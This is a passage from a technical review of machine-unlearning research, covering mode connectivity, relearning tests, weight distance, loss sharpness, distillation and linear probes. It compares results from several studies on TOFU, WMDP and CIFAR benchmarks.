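NPO's result needs a second control. Its updates become very small soon after unlearning starts, so the unlearned model may stay close to the original. The original may itself connect smoothly to the retrained model, since both are fine-tuned from the same weights on mostly the same data. In that case, any method that moves the model only a little might pass the test, whether or not it imitates retraining. Testing along a straight line from the original to the retrained model would show whether this explains the result. NPO may also end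 up closer to retraining, as Zhang and colleagues' output comparisons suggested.

#### Barriers that come from neuron order

A barrier may also exist only because two networks that perform the same computation order their neurons differently. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) presents a method that reorders one network's neurons to match another's. The method ran in seconds and completely removed the barriers between some independently trained models. Transformers have symmetries besides neuron order. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues took these into account in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) and found straight paths with little or no barrier between independently trained image transformers, and between GPT-2 models.

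Researchers should align the neurons of two networks before treating a barrier between them as evidence of different mechanisms. Alignment matters most for classifiers retrained from scratch. Two language models that start from the same pretrained weights probably still have most of their neurons in corresponding positions, so differences in neuron order are less likely to explain the barriers on TOFU.

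### Averaging models along a path

Cheng and Amiri also use paths to build a new model. They average the weights of the two networks at the ends of the path and three evenly spaced networks between them. On WMDP, this reduced accuracy from 24.1% for NPO alone to 21.5%, which they count as better unlearning.

NPO's 24.1% was already at chance (25%), so this test could not detect any further loss of knowledge. The averaged model's 21.5% on the cybersecurity questions is lower than guessing would produce. The model may be choosing a letter that is correct less often than the others, or it may still have information that leads it away from the right answers. Either would lower the score without removing any more knowledge.

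A smooth curved path also doesn't guarantee that averaging models along it will produce a good model. In the toy network, five evenly spaced points on the curve are (−1, 0), (−0.5, 0.75), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.75) and (1, 0). None of them has a loss above 0.0625, but their average, (0, 0.5), lies off the curve and has a loss of 0.56. Averaging may work better in real networks, especially when the path is nearly straight, but the averaged model needs to be tested separately for both forgetting and utility.

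Mixing the weights of two networks can bring small gains in ordinary training. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) trained 100 image classifiers at each of several widths and aligned them in pairs. Moving one of the widest classifiers 10% of the way toward its partner raised test accuracy by an average of 0.18 percentage points. The average gain disappeared without alignment or when the move was in a random direction. Accuracy fell toward the middle of the line between the two classifiers, so only mixtures close to one of them benefited.

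Cheng and Amiri found more promising evidence on relearning when they fine-tuned unlearned models on general Wikipedia text and then tested them on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. NPO's unlearning deteriorated quickly, while the averaged model's deteriorated much less. They attribute the difference to a flatter loss around the averaged weights. General damage to the averaged model could also slow relearning, and MMLU scores from before and after the fine-tuning would help separate the two explanations.

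### Searching a curved path for an unlearned model

In *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning*, Shi and Wang (2025) use a path to produce an unlearned model, a method they call "mode connectivity unlearning" (MCU). They presented the work at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Cheng and Amiri's framework has the same abbreviation, but there it stands for "mode connectivity in unlearning", a property of existing models.

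Shi and Wang's path starts at the original model. It ends at a model that has already gone through some other unlearning method, by default NegGrad+, the classifier version of GradDiff. They then train the control point of a quadratic curve between the two to minimize

E over t of [ L_retain(θ(t)) − β · L_forget(θ(t)) ]

This is a GradDiff-style loss at a random point on the curve, so training the curve is a form of unlearning. The coefficient β limits forgetting by dropping to zero once accuracy on the forget set has fallen to a target. For a random forget set, the target is the original model's accuracy on unseen images, and for a whole class it is 0%. Otherwise, β is 0.1 if accuracy on the retain set is relatively further from its target, and 0.5 if accuracy on the forget set is.

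To save time, the researchers update only some of the network's weight matrices. They leave out the 10% with the largest average gradients on the retain set and keep those whose average gradients on the forget set are in the top half. In a test with a stricter mask, skipping whole matrices sped up the backward pass, which computes gradients, by about 75%.

The last step is to choose a point on the curve. In Shi and Wang's experiments, the best point always lay between t = 0.75 and t = 1, so they test the networks at those two values and interpolate to estimate where accuracy comes closest to the targets. The network at t = 0.75 is a weighted average of the already unlearned model (56.25%), the control point (37.5%) and the original model (6.25%).

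One experiment on CIFAR-10, with a random 10% forget set, compared each method with a retrained model on forget, retain and test accuracy and a membership-inference score. Across these four scores, NegGrad+ differed from the retrained model by an average of 2.97 percentage points, and the model from the curve differed by 1.00. Producing the model from the curve took 6.8 minutes, compared with 3.0 for NegGrad+ and 106 for retraining. For all seven unlearning methods used to produce the far end of the curve, the model from the curve was closer to the retrained model than the one at the far end, and the average difference fell by about half.

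The benefit varied with the task. When the forget set was a whole CIFAR-10 class, saliency unlearning was already within 0.04 points of the retrained model on average, and the curve came within 0.03. On Tiny-ImageNet with a random 10% forget set, the average difference fell from 8.65 to 5.67 points, but accuracy on the retain set was 92.9%, against 99.5% for the retrained model.

For the three unlearning methods that Shi and Wang tested this way, no mixture on the straight line between the original and unlearned models was better than the unlearned model itself. The curve kept its advantage when they chose the best checkpoint from each competing method's training by the same rule, so the gain probably does not come only from having more models to choose from. But the curve also adds a second round of training, so a fuller comparison would give a single model the same extra training and the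 same adjustable β.

Shi and Wang also argue mathematically that one unlearned model can't be enough, because different examples reach their best state of unlearning at different times. If those times were independent and uniform over ten epochs (passes through the data), it would take about 3 × 10⁹⁹ training runs to have a 95% chance of one in which all 100 forget examples reached that state in the same epoch. They acknowledge that the times are probably correlated, which would lower the number. A continuous path contains infinitely many models, but none is guaranteed to be best for all 100 examples, and the user still has to pick one.

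## Weight distance, loss shape and recovery after further training

A relearning test needs a retrained model as a control, to show how much of the recovery is only new learning. Siddiqui and colleagues give both models the same extra training, which may include examples from one part of the forget set, and measure accuracy only on the other part. The failure of unlearning is then

excess = accuracy of the unlearned model after extra training − accuracy of the retrained model after extra training

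and a perfect method leaves no excess.

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) trained models further on TOFU's invented authors for increasing numbers of passes, with the forget set included. They measured extraction strength, which is high if a model can finish an answer from its first few words. After one pass through the data, the retrained control scored 0.07, NPO 0.14 and RMU 0.46. After ten passes, the scores were 0.37, 0.82 and nearly 1. Any model eventually learns the answers, so NPO's 0.82 is a poor measure of unlearning unless one subtracts the control's 0.37.

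The control matters even when the extra training leaves out the facts in question. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* describes a test on Phi-1.5, which came out before TOFU and so had no information about the dataset's fictional authors to forget. The researchers turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them, and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the others rose significantly, which the researchers attribute to spurious correlations between the questions.

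Recovery also depends on the form of the extra training data. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, training on questions about other people restored forgotten answers when the questions had the same sentence structure as the forgotten ones, while training on text about the same people in a different format did not. A relearning test that uses only one kind of text may therefore miss answers that another kind would recover.

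Few studies of language models include a control model trained on the same data without the forget set, because this means training each model twice. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) includes one for each of its 45 combinations of model and random seed. The extra training limited the study to small and midsize models.

### Recovery from the retain set alone

Siddiqui and colleagues could run the control because they used ResNet-18, an image classifier with only about 11 million weights. They trained it on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs, spent 100 epochs unlearning 500 images, and then trained it for ten more epochs on the retain set, with 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten images added.

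They first compared typical, random and atypical airplanes, using published scores of how consistently classifiers recognize each image. Typical airplanes were useless for the test because the retrained model already recognized essentially all of them and had nothing to relearn. Randomly chosen airplanes were nearly as uninformative, since most are typical. The retrained model got just under half of the atypical airplanes right, which left room for a difference to show.

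Unlearning with random labeling, SCRUB or circuit breakers lowered accuracy on the atypical airplanes to around 50%, close to the retrained model's level. Further training on the retain set alone then raised it to nearly 100%, while the same training hardly changed the retrained model's accuracy. When the researchers added some of the forgotten airplanes to the training, the retrained model's accuracy rose slightly. When the forget set consisted of atypical images from all ten classes, adding some of them didn't raise the retrained model's accuracy, because learning some atypical images doesn't help with others, but many of the unlearned models still returned to nearly 100%.

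The unlearned models might simply have learned more about airplanes from the extra training on the retain set. To check this, the researchers replaced the retain set with test images that the models had never seen. The models should learn at least as much about airplanes from new images as from old ones, but recovery was weaker, especially when the training data included few or no forgotten images. The retain images seem to help because the network originally learned them together with the forgotten ones.

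Other common tests gave no warning. A simple membership-inference attack was right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB and 55.0% for circuit breakers, compared with 52.2% for the retrained model and 50% for guessing. Rounding the weights to fewer bits, which can bring back forgotten text in language models, had almost no effect on these classifiers until they broke down. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a defense that trains a model against simulated relearning, had worked on language models but added no protection here.

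### Distance from the original model

Siddiqui and colleagues suspected that the vulnerable models had not moved far enough from the original model. They measured the L2 distance between the two, which is the square root of the summed squared changes in all the weights, and looked for a loss barrier on the straight line between them.

| Method | Distance from the original | Barrier on the line to the original | Resistance to relearning on CIFAR-10 |
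|---|---|---|---|
| Random labeling, SCRUB, circuit breakers | Small | None | Very little |
| L1-sparse, L2 weight decay | Larger | Yes | Some |
| CBFT | Fairly small | The highest | Little |
| Weight Distortion, Weight Dist Reg | The largest | Lower than CBFT's | The most |

Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then fine-tunes on the retain set. With 11 million weights, the noise alone moves the model a distance of about 0.02 × √11,000,000, or 66. Weight Dist Reg makes the distance part of the objective and minimizes

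L_retain(θ) − μ · ‖θ − θ_orig‖

where μ is a positive constant. Neither method uses the forget set, except by leaving it out of the fine-tuning. They resemble a partial retraining, in which the network moves away from its old solution and then has to perform well with only the retain data to guide it.

CBFT aims for a barrier instead of a distance and minimizes

L_retain(θ) − 0.001 · L_all( (θ + θ_orig)/2 )

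where L_all is the loss on the retain and forget sets together. The second term makes the network halfway between the two models as bad as possible. CBFT did produce a higher barrier than the other methods, but the model stayed fairly close to the original and was much less resistant than those from Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg. It is the one case in which the two measures give opposite predictions, and distance was right. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that distance is the more reliable predictor.

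One method on one dataset is weak evidence for that ranking, and CBFT was significantly resistant on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Distance-based methods can also fail. Weight Dist Reg became vulnerable when the researchers switched to ResNet-34, a network with almost twice as many weights, and kept the old settings.

#### The cost in accuracy

The most resistant methods also had the lowest test accuracy. The table compares L2 weight decay, an older method, with Weight Distortion after short and long unlearning runs. All figures except the epochs are percentages.

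| Method | Unlearning epochs | Test accuracy | Forget accuracy | Forget accuracy after training on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 weight decay | 1 | 93.8 | 100 | 100 |
| L2 weight decay | 100 | 88.2 | 41.8 | 66.1 |
| Weight Distortion | 1 | 84.5 | 43.5 | 61.1 |
| Weight Distortion | 100 | 86.0 | 45.8 | 58.6 |

After one epoch of weight decay, the model had forgotten nothing, so its test accuracy of 93.8% is probably close to the original model's. Weight Distortion lowered test accuracy by roughly eight points. Extra training on the retain set recovered about half of that loss, raising test accuracy to 89.6%. Accuracy on the forgotten airplanes was then 58.6%, at least eight points above the retrained model's, so the method removed only part of the excess.

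Weight Distortion was almost as resistant to recovery after one epoch of unlearning as after 100, while weight decay needed all 100. The one-epoch result matters most in practice because 100 epochs of unlearning took about 2.5 hours and training the original model took three, so anyone with that much time could retrain instead.

### Which weights move

Chen and colleagues object that distance doesn't show which weights changed. They added random noise to the MLP weights of the language model Qwen2.5-14B until the model was 404 units from the original, nearly as far as their own unlearning method moved it (443). The noisy model still answered 56.2% of WMDP's cybersecurity questions correctly, compared with 58.3% for the original.

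They propose to measure whether the changes fall on weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. Take a layer that computes y_i = Σ_j W_ij x_j, where x_j is the activation of input j. Let f_j and r_j be the typical size of x_j on forget and retain data. Each weight of the original model gets two importance scores:

F_ij = |W_ij| · f_j / r_j

R_ij = |W_ij| · r_j / f_j

(A tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero.) If D_ij is the squared change in the weight, the forget-retain alignment gap is

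FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

where cos is the cosine similarity over all the weights in the attention and MLP layers. Suppose a layer has just two weights, both equal to 1, with f = (2, 1) and r = (1, 2). Then F = (2, 0.5) and R = (0.5, 2). Changing only the first weight gives a gap of 0.97 − 0.24 = 0.73, and changing only the second gives −0.73. Changing both equally gives zero, however large the change, because cosine similarity ignores size.

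The reason to expect this score to predict relearning comes from the gradient. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂W_ij = (∂L/∂y_i) · x_j

If input j is zero on all retain data (x_j = 0), the gradient for any weight on that input is also zero. Training on the retain set therefore cannot move the weight, and any change that unlearning made to it survives. This argument covers only the first small step, because later training can alter earlier layers and make x_j nonzero. It is also weaker if the further training includes forget data, which activate the input directly.

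#### Results on TOFU

Chen and colleagues based a method on this idea, called forget-retain pruning (FRP). It sets a small share of the MLP weights to zero, choosing those with high F and low R. They compared it with the usual fine-tuning methods and with selective pruning, an older method that chooses whole neurons in a similar way. The table gives averages over TOFU's three forget sets for Llama-3.2-1B.

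| Model | Utility | Extraction strength | After training on retain data | After training on retain and forget data | Distance | FRAG × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.596 | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 | – | – |
| GradDiff | 0.498 | 0.123 | 0.256 | 0.441 | 0.57 | 0.003 |
| NPO | 0.487 | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.331 | 0.75 | 0.000 |
| RMU | 0.561 | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 | 0.77 | 0.004 |
| Selective pruning | 0.486 | 0.124 | 0.171 | 0.237 | 120.6 | 0.393 |
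| FRP | 0.494 | 0.099 | 0.133 | 0.201 | 81.4 | 3.020 |

The two pruning methods moved the model's weights over 100 times as far as the fine-tuning methods did, and the pruned models recovered less after further training, as Siddiqui and colleagues would predict. But FRP moved the weights only two-thirds as far as selective pruning did, and its model still recovered less, at about the same utility. The alignment gap correctly predicts which of these two methods allows less recovery, but weight distance does not. FRP's resistance to recovery also came with utility well below the retrained model's.

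Weight distance also fails to predict recovery on the larger Llama-3.2-3B. There, NPO and RMU moved the weights almost the same distance (1.51 and 1.49) and left the model with the same utility. Training on retain and forget data then raised extraction strength by 0.20 for NPO and 0.70 for RMU. The alignment gap doesn't predict this difference either. It is slightly higher for RMU, which should have made RMU more resistant.

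Chen and colleagues report the rank correlation between each measure and the amount recovered. A correlation of −1 would mean that a higher score always goes with less recovery. Over 30 models, it was −0.78 for the alignment gap and −0.36 for distance. Without FRP, which they exclude because it is built on the alignment gap, they report −0.85 and −0.71 for the gap at the two model sizes, and −0.36 and +0.13 for distance. Correlations recalculated from their published scores for individual models match both of these figures for distance. For the gap, however, the recalculated correlations are no stronger than about −0.4 at either size, and rounding can't account for the difference.

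The published scores support only a coarse distinction between pruning and fine-tuning. Among the fine-tuned 1B models, NPO on the smallest forget set had the lowest gap and recovered least of all. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the score barely separates fine-tuning methods, which are the ones most people use, so evaluating those methods still requires the relearning test.

Whether unlearning appears successful also depends on the data used in the relearning test. With the largest forget set and the 3B model, RMU's extraction strength rose only from 0.03 to 0.06 after training on retain data, which matches the retrained model. After training on both retain and forget data, it reached 0.81, compared with 0.08 for the retrained model.

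On TOFU, loss barriers did not help predict how much a model would recover after further training. All 42 models from GradDiff, NPO, RMU and FRP had a barrier of exactly zero on the line between their weights and the original model's, although their recovery differed greatly. Only selective pruning produced barriers.

### Learning coefficients

Distance compares two points in weight space. Another approach looks at the shape of the loss around a single point. The local learning coefficient, which comes from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory, measures how fast the region of nearly-as-good weights shrinks as one demands a lower loss. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, define it through the volume V(ε) of the nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. In the simplest case, as ε approaches zero,

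V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

and the exponent λ is the learning coefficient. For the loss w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc of area πε, so halving ε halves the area and λ is 1. For w₁²w₂⁴, λ is 1/4, and halving ε shrinks the region by only 16%. A low coefficient means that many combinations of weights do about equally well.

Nobody can measure such volumes directly in a large network. Instead, researchers let the weights wander randomly near the trained model w*, with a pull toward low loss and another back toward w*, and compute

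λ ≈ nβ · ( average L(w) − L(w*) )

where n is the number of training examples and β is 1/log n. Furman and Lau checked this method on networks without nonlinear functions, for which theory gives the exact answer, and it was accurate for up to 100 million weights. There is no exact answer to check against for ordinary deep networks.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) introduces two versions of the local learning coefficient. The weight-refined version lets only some of the weights vary, such as those of one layer, and the data-refined version computes the loss on a chosen kind of data. Together they can indicate how much a layer matters for the forget set and for the retain set.

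In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, presented at a 2025 workshop, Muhamed and Smith applied these measures to unlearning. They used eight-layer transformers with 1, 8 and 28 million weights, with Harry Potter as the forget set and TinyStories, simple children's stories, as the retain set. GA lowered the coefficient about equally in every layer, which they interpret as unselective damage. With RMU, the layers became similar to one another on the forget set but stayed different on the retain set. The coefficient also rose suddenly at the layer where RMU intervenes, clearly enough to identify that layer from the coefficients alone. The differences between methods grew with model size. They also report a distinct pattern for NPO, but their poster describes only those of GA and RMU.

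The RMU result fits its objective, which pushes all forget-set activations at one layer toward the same target. The GA result is harder to interpret because the coefficient is defined at a minimum of the loss, and GA moves the model away from any minimum on the forget set. If nearby weights have lower loss, the average in the formula drops and the estimate can even become negative. A falling coefficient on forget data could therefore mean only that the model is no longer at a minimum.

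Muhamed and Smith treat similar coefficients across layers on forget data as a sign of good unlearning. That interpretation depends on whether a model trained without Harry Potter would show the same pattern, and the poster doesn't include such a model. The reported patterns correlate with forgetting and utility, so they are useful for diagnosis, but no experiment has yet changed the coefficients to test whether this affects relearning.

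### Sharpness-aware unlearning

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, changed the shape of the loss on purpose. If a small change to the weights can undo unlearning, then training should look for weights where no small change can. They replace the forget loss ℓ_f(θ) with its worst value nearby,

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ_f(θ + δ)

where δ is a change to the weights and ρ is a small radius. This is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a technique from ordinary training. For a small δ, the loss is approximately ℓ_f(θ) + δ · ∇ℓ_f(θ). The dot product is largest when δ points along the gradient and has the full length ρ, so the worst value is about

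ℓ_f(θ) + ρ · ‖∇ℓ_f(θ)‖

The method thus penalizes the steepness of the forget loss. Each step moves the weights a distance ρ uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the weights from before the move. At ρ = 0.001 the method helped little, and at 0.1 it interfered with the unlearning, so the researchers used 0.01.

They also tried four other ways of smoothing the loss: averaging it over random changes to the weights, penalizing the gradient directly, penalizing curvature, and averaging the weights from different points in training. The table gives percent accuracy on WMDP's biology questions before and after two relearning tests, one weaker and one stronger. Guessing would score 25%.

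| Method | MMLU | After unlearning | After the weaker test | After the stronger test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44 | 26 | 43 | 63 |
| NPO with SAM | 42 | 26 | 30 | 55 |
| NPO with random smoothing | 41 | 26 | 35 | 59 |
| NPO with a gradient penalty | 45 | 27 | 39 | 57 |
| NPO with a curvature penalty | 43 | 25 | 38 | 57 |
| NPO with weight averaging | 46 | 26 | 31 | 60 |

SAM helped most in both tests but lowered the MMLU score by two points. In the stronger test, plain NPO returned almost to the original model's level, and every smoothed version recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. Smoothing therefore delays recovery more than it prevents it. WMDP has no retrained model for comparison, so nobody knows how fast a model without this knowledge would have learned it.

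#### What the loss plots show

Fan and colleagues illustrate the effect with three-dimensional plots of the prediction loss on the forget set. They plot the loss at θ + x·r₁ + y·r₂, where θ is the unlearned model's weights and r₁ and r₂ are random directions in weight space. The loss changes sharply around θ for plain NPO, while the surface is much flatter for all five smoothed versions.

These plots are weaker evidence than the table. The model has about seven billion weights, and in that many dimensions a random direction is almost exactly at right angles to any given direction, with a typical cosine of about 0.00001. Relearning follows the gradient on its training data, and the loss surface can be steep in that direction even if it is flat in both plotted directions.

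The plots also show the prediction loss, whereas SAM smooths the NPO loss. Because NPO's weight w shrinks as the model forgets, the NPO loss can be nearly flat where the prediction loss is still steep, and SAM would have little to penalize there. Measuring the slope of the prediction loss along the actual path of relearning would test the explanation more directly.

Another problem with steepness is that rescaling a ReLU network's weights can change how steep the loss looks without changing the network's output. Furman and Lau discuss this in connection with the learning coefficient, which such rescaling doesn't affect.

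### Causes or correlates

Neither weight distance from the original model nor a loss barrier between the two is enough to make forgetting last. If an unlearned model relearns easily, reordering its neurons moves it far from the original and usually puts it behind a high barrier. Under further training, the reordered model changes in exactly the same way apart from the order of its neurons, so it relearns just as fast. When distance does predict resistance to relearning, the cause must be something else the unlearning method did to the network.

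Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* by holding outputs fixed and varying the starting weights. They trained a language model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second one on English alone. The task was to forget Korean, so the English-only model is the retrained model. They trained two students to copy the English-only model's outputs on both languages, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

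Both students ended up with nearly the same outputs as the retrained model. The researchers then trained all three on Korean. The student that started from random weights learned at about the same speed as the retrained model, but the one that started from the bilingual model learned much faster. The same happened when the researchers removed multiplication and division from a model trained on arithmetic. A model can therefore match a retrained model's outputs almost perfectly and still keep something in its weights that makes relearning easier.

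In practice, there is no retrained model to copy, so Lee and colleagues also used models unlearned with GradDiff, RMU and a method that makes outputs as uncertain as possible. They trained a new network from random weights to copy each unlearned model. The copies relearned more slowly than the models they copied, some at close to the retrained model's speed. RMU's copy did less well on arithmetic, where the original RMU model had also unlearned less cleanly.

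Starting from random weights takes a lot of computation, so they built a version with a dial:

θ_start = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · b · N

Here N is a set of random weights, b is a constant (0.1 in most of the experiments), and α ranges from 0, which leaves the unlearned model unchanged, toward 1, which erases it. The damaged network is then trained to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs. A larger α requires more computation and gives more resistance. At its strongest setting, the method matched the retrained model's resistance with 60–80% of the computation.

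This is the best evidence for a cause, because the researchers set the amount of damage themselves. It also suggests why Weight Distortion works. Both methods first destroy the information in the weights, then rebuild the network from a source that doesn't include the forgotten material. Weight distance grows in the process, but shrinking the weights without adding noise was also effective, so random displacement doesn't seem essential. Changing the amount of damage also changes several other things, including how long the network trains afterwards, and the experiments don't fully separate their effects.

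The SAM results are also evidence of an effect, because relearning slowed down when Fan and colleagues changed the training objective, but the results don't show that flatness was the reason. Cheng and Amiri also attribute the slower relearning of their averaged models to flatness, on similar evidence.

*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) compares flatness with another explanation for how well models unlearn, rather than how they relearn. The researchers applied GA to three classifiers of house numbers. One was an ordinary model, one had trained with SAM to reach a flat minimum, and one had "grokked", meaning it had kept training until it suddenly began to generalize much better. With 30% of the data in the forget set, GA left the ordinary model with 12.7% accuracy on that set and 30.4% on the retain set. The SAM model did somewhat better, with 9.1% and 33.3%, and the grokked model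 did best, with 1.7% and 38.7%, though all three lost most of their utility. Flatness accounted for only part of the grokked model's advantage, and the researchers attribute the rest to how it represents its inputs.

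## What hidden representations show after unlearning

A network may stop outputting forgotten material but still compute it in its hidden layers. To check, researchers record a layer's activations on forget-set inputs and test what those activations still distinguish. Image classifiers are the easiest networks to start with because the labels specify exactly what the network should have forgotten.

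### Reading a forgotten class

A classifier has two parts. All the layers except the last turn an image x into a vector φ(x), its features. The last layer turns the features into a score for each class k:

score_k = w_k · φ(x) + b_k

Here w_k is a vector of weights for class k and b_k is a constant. The network picks the class with the highest score. It may stop giving the label "airplane" because its features for airplane images have changed, or because only the last layer's weights have changed.

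A linear probe tests whether a network's features still separate a forgotten class, such as airplanes, from the other classes. Researchers freeze the features, replace the last layer and train the new one on labeled images of every class, including airplanes. If the new layer recognizes airplanes, the features still separate them. Nearest-class-center accuracy requires no training. Researchers average the features of each class, assign each test image to the class with the closest average, and count how often that class is correct.

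Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, used both tests on classifiers that had forgotten whole classes. On CIFAR-10, they removed each of the ten classes in turn and averaged the results. They also tested two methods not covered so far, UNSIR and SVD projection. UNSIR trains the network on noise designed to raise its error on the forgotten class, then repairs the damage with retain data. SVD projection weakens the directions in the network's activations that are used mainly for the forgotten class. The table gives percent accuracy on test images of the forgotten class.

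| Model | Its own output | Linear probe | Nearest class center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 77.4 | 47.1 |
| Random labeling | 0.0 | 92.5 | 80.3 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 92.6 | 93.7 |
| UNSIR | 0.5 | 85.3 | 62.7 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 74.8 | 55.3 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0 | 67.1 | 52.0 |
| SVD projection | 0.0 | 61.8 | 34.5 |

Random labeling and SalUn left the features almost as informative as before, as expected from their objective, although every method appeared to succeed when judged by its outputs. Gao and colleagues also tracked random labeling as it removed airplanes. Output accuracy fell to nearly zero within the first few iterations, while scores on both feature tests stayed high throughout.

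The retrained model never saw the forgotten class, yet a probe on its features classified 77.4% of that class's images correctly. Features that a network learns from birds, ships and trucks also work fairly well for airplanes, and the probe trains on labeled airplanes. A probe's ability to recognize the forgotten class is therefore not evidence that unlearning failed. As in a relearning test, the useful comparison is with the retrained model. Probe accuracy is higher than the retrained model's by about 15 points for random labeling and SalUn and 8 points for UNSIR, and lower for the other three methods.

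The excess depends heavily on how many classes the network has to forget. The next table gives probe accuracy on the forgotten classes for CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100) and Tiny-ImageNet (200).

| Classes forgotten | Original | Retrained | Random labeling | SalUn | SCRUB | NegGrad+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 94.0 | 77.4 | 92.5 | 92.6 | 74.8 | 67.1 |
| 3 of 10 | 94.0 | 67.3 | 90.3 | 89.6 | 78.2 | 73.9 |
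| 1 of 100 | 75.0 | 85.2 | 79.0 | 77.8 | 72.4 | 67.2 |
| 10 of 100 | 75.9 | 60.9 | 72.1 | 72.7 | 66.9 | 62.3 |
| 1 of 200 | 60.8 | 46.4 | 58.0 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| 20 of 200 | 66.1 | 30.4 | 57.8 | 56.5 | 56.9 | 54.7 |

When one class of 100 is forgotten, a probe can identify it more easily from the retrained model than from the original. One possible reason is that training packs the 99 known classes into tight clusters, which leaves room for the probe to separate a new one. When 20 classes of 200 are forgotten, the retrained model's score drops to 30.4%, and all four methods exceed it by at least 24 points. SCRUB and NegGrad+ appear to remove the forgotten information when they forget one CIFAR-10 class, but not when they forget three. Single-class tests, which are common, may therefore miss information that these methods fail to remove.

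#### Choosing a target for the probe

Gao and colleagues treat lower probe accuracy as better, even below the retrained model's level. That is right if the goal is to prevent anyone from building an airplane detector from the network, though retraining itself fails by that standard. If the goal is to remove the influence of the training images, the target is the retrained model's accuracy, which is 77.4% on CIFAR-10, and SCRUB's 74.8% is closer to it than SVD projection's 61.8%.

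The second aim does more harm to the network's recognition of the classes it should keep, because features that separate airplanes from birds also help it recognize birds. It can also reveal to an observer what the network's owner removed, as other kinds of excessive forgetting can.

### When the last layer no longer matches the features

Gao and colleagues use neural collapse, a pattern Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020, to explain the gap between outputs and features. When training continues until the training error is close to zero, the features of all images in a class converge on their average, the class mean. The class means spread out at equal angles around their common center, as far apart as possible. Each weight vector w_k comes to point in the same direction as its class mean, and the network in effect picks the nearest class mean.

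This suggests a measure of how well the last layer matches the features. If μ_k is the mean of class k and μ_G is the average of all the class means, then

misalignment = ‖ w_k/‖w_k‖ − (μ_k − μ_G)/‖μ_k − μ_G‖ ‖

This is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions. After unlearning on CIFAR-10, it stayed about the same for the retained classes but rose sharply for the forgotten one.

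An example with three classes shows how this is enough to hide a class. In a collapsed network with two features, the class means lie at 120 degrees to one another:

μ₁ = (1, 0), μ₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), μ₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The weight vectors equal the means. An image of class 1 has features (1, 0) and gets the scores 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the network picks class 1. Reversing only w₁, to (−1, 0), changes the scores for the same image to −1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the network no longer picks class 1. An image of class 2 now gets 0.5, 1 and −0.5, so the network still picks class 2, and class 3 works the same way. Accuracy is 0% on the forgotten class and 100% on the others, but the features have not changed.

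Gao and colleagues prove that the NegGrad+ objective, with a penalty on large weights, leads to this kind of solution. The forgotten class's weight vector points directly away from its class mean, while the other weight vectors point slightly toward it. The proof assumes that the original network has fully collapsed and that its features stay fixed during unlearning. It therefore shows that changing the last layer is sufficient, but doesn't establish that the methods leave the rest of the network unchanged.

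Each method was run again with only the last layer updated, to test whether changing that layer is enough in practice. The layer holds about 5,000 of ResNet-18's 11 million weights. With one CIFAR-10 class to forget, all six methods in the first table brought accuracy on that class to essentially zero, and kept slightly higher accuracy on the other classes than when they updated the whole network. Even plain fine-tuning on the retain set brought accuracy on the forgotten class to 0%, compared with 47.7% when it could change every weight.

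Gao and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly suppress outputs. Their results support this for random labeling and SalUn, but less so for SCRUB and NegGrad+. SCRUB and NegGrad+ lowered probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 19 and 27 points, which they could not have done by changing the last layer alone.

#### Tying the last layer to the features

Their remedy sets every last-layer weight vector w_k to the direction of its current class mean at the start of each epoch, then holds it fixed while the unlearning loss updates the rest of the network. Because the weights can no longer turn away from the features, training can lower the loss only by changing the features.

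| Method with class-mean weights, CIFAR-10, one class | Output on forgotten class | Probe on forgotten class | Output on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labeling | 80.7 | 85.7 | 94.3 |
| SalUn | 78.1 | 84.7 | 94.3 |
| NegGrad+ | 54.5 | 68.0 | 91.9 |
| SCRUB | 33.8 | 60.7 | 92.5 |
| UNSIR | 12.9 | 31.2 | 91.8 |

With the remedy, most of the methods fail the ordinary test. After random labeling, the network still correctly names four-fifths of the forgotten images, which suggests that the method had relied heavily on the last layer. The remedy does not improve NegGrad+'s probe score, which was 67.1% without it.

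Gao and colleagues write that the remedy consistently makes forgotten classes harder to read than retraining does, but only UNSIR shows this across all six of their combinations of dataset and number of classes. UNSIR's 31.2% is 46 points below the retrained model's result, so it does well at making a class unreadable but imitates retraining poorly.

### Measuring drift in a language model

Studies of language models more often measure how far the activations have moved overall, because facts about an author don't come as a labeled class. Xu and colleagues use four measures, and for each they run the same texts through the original, unlearned and relearned models.

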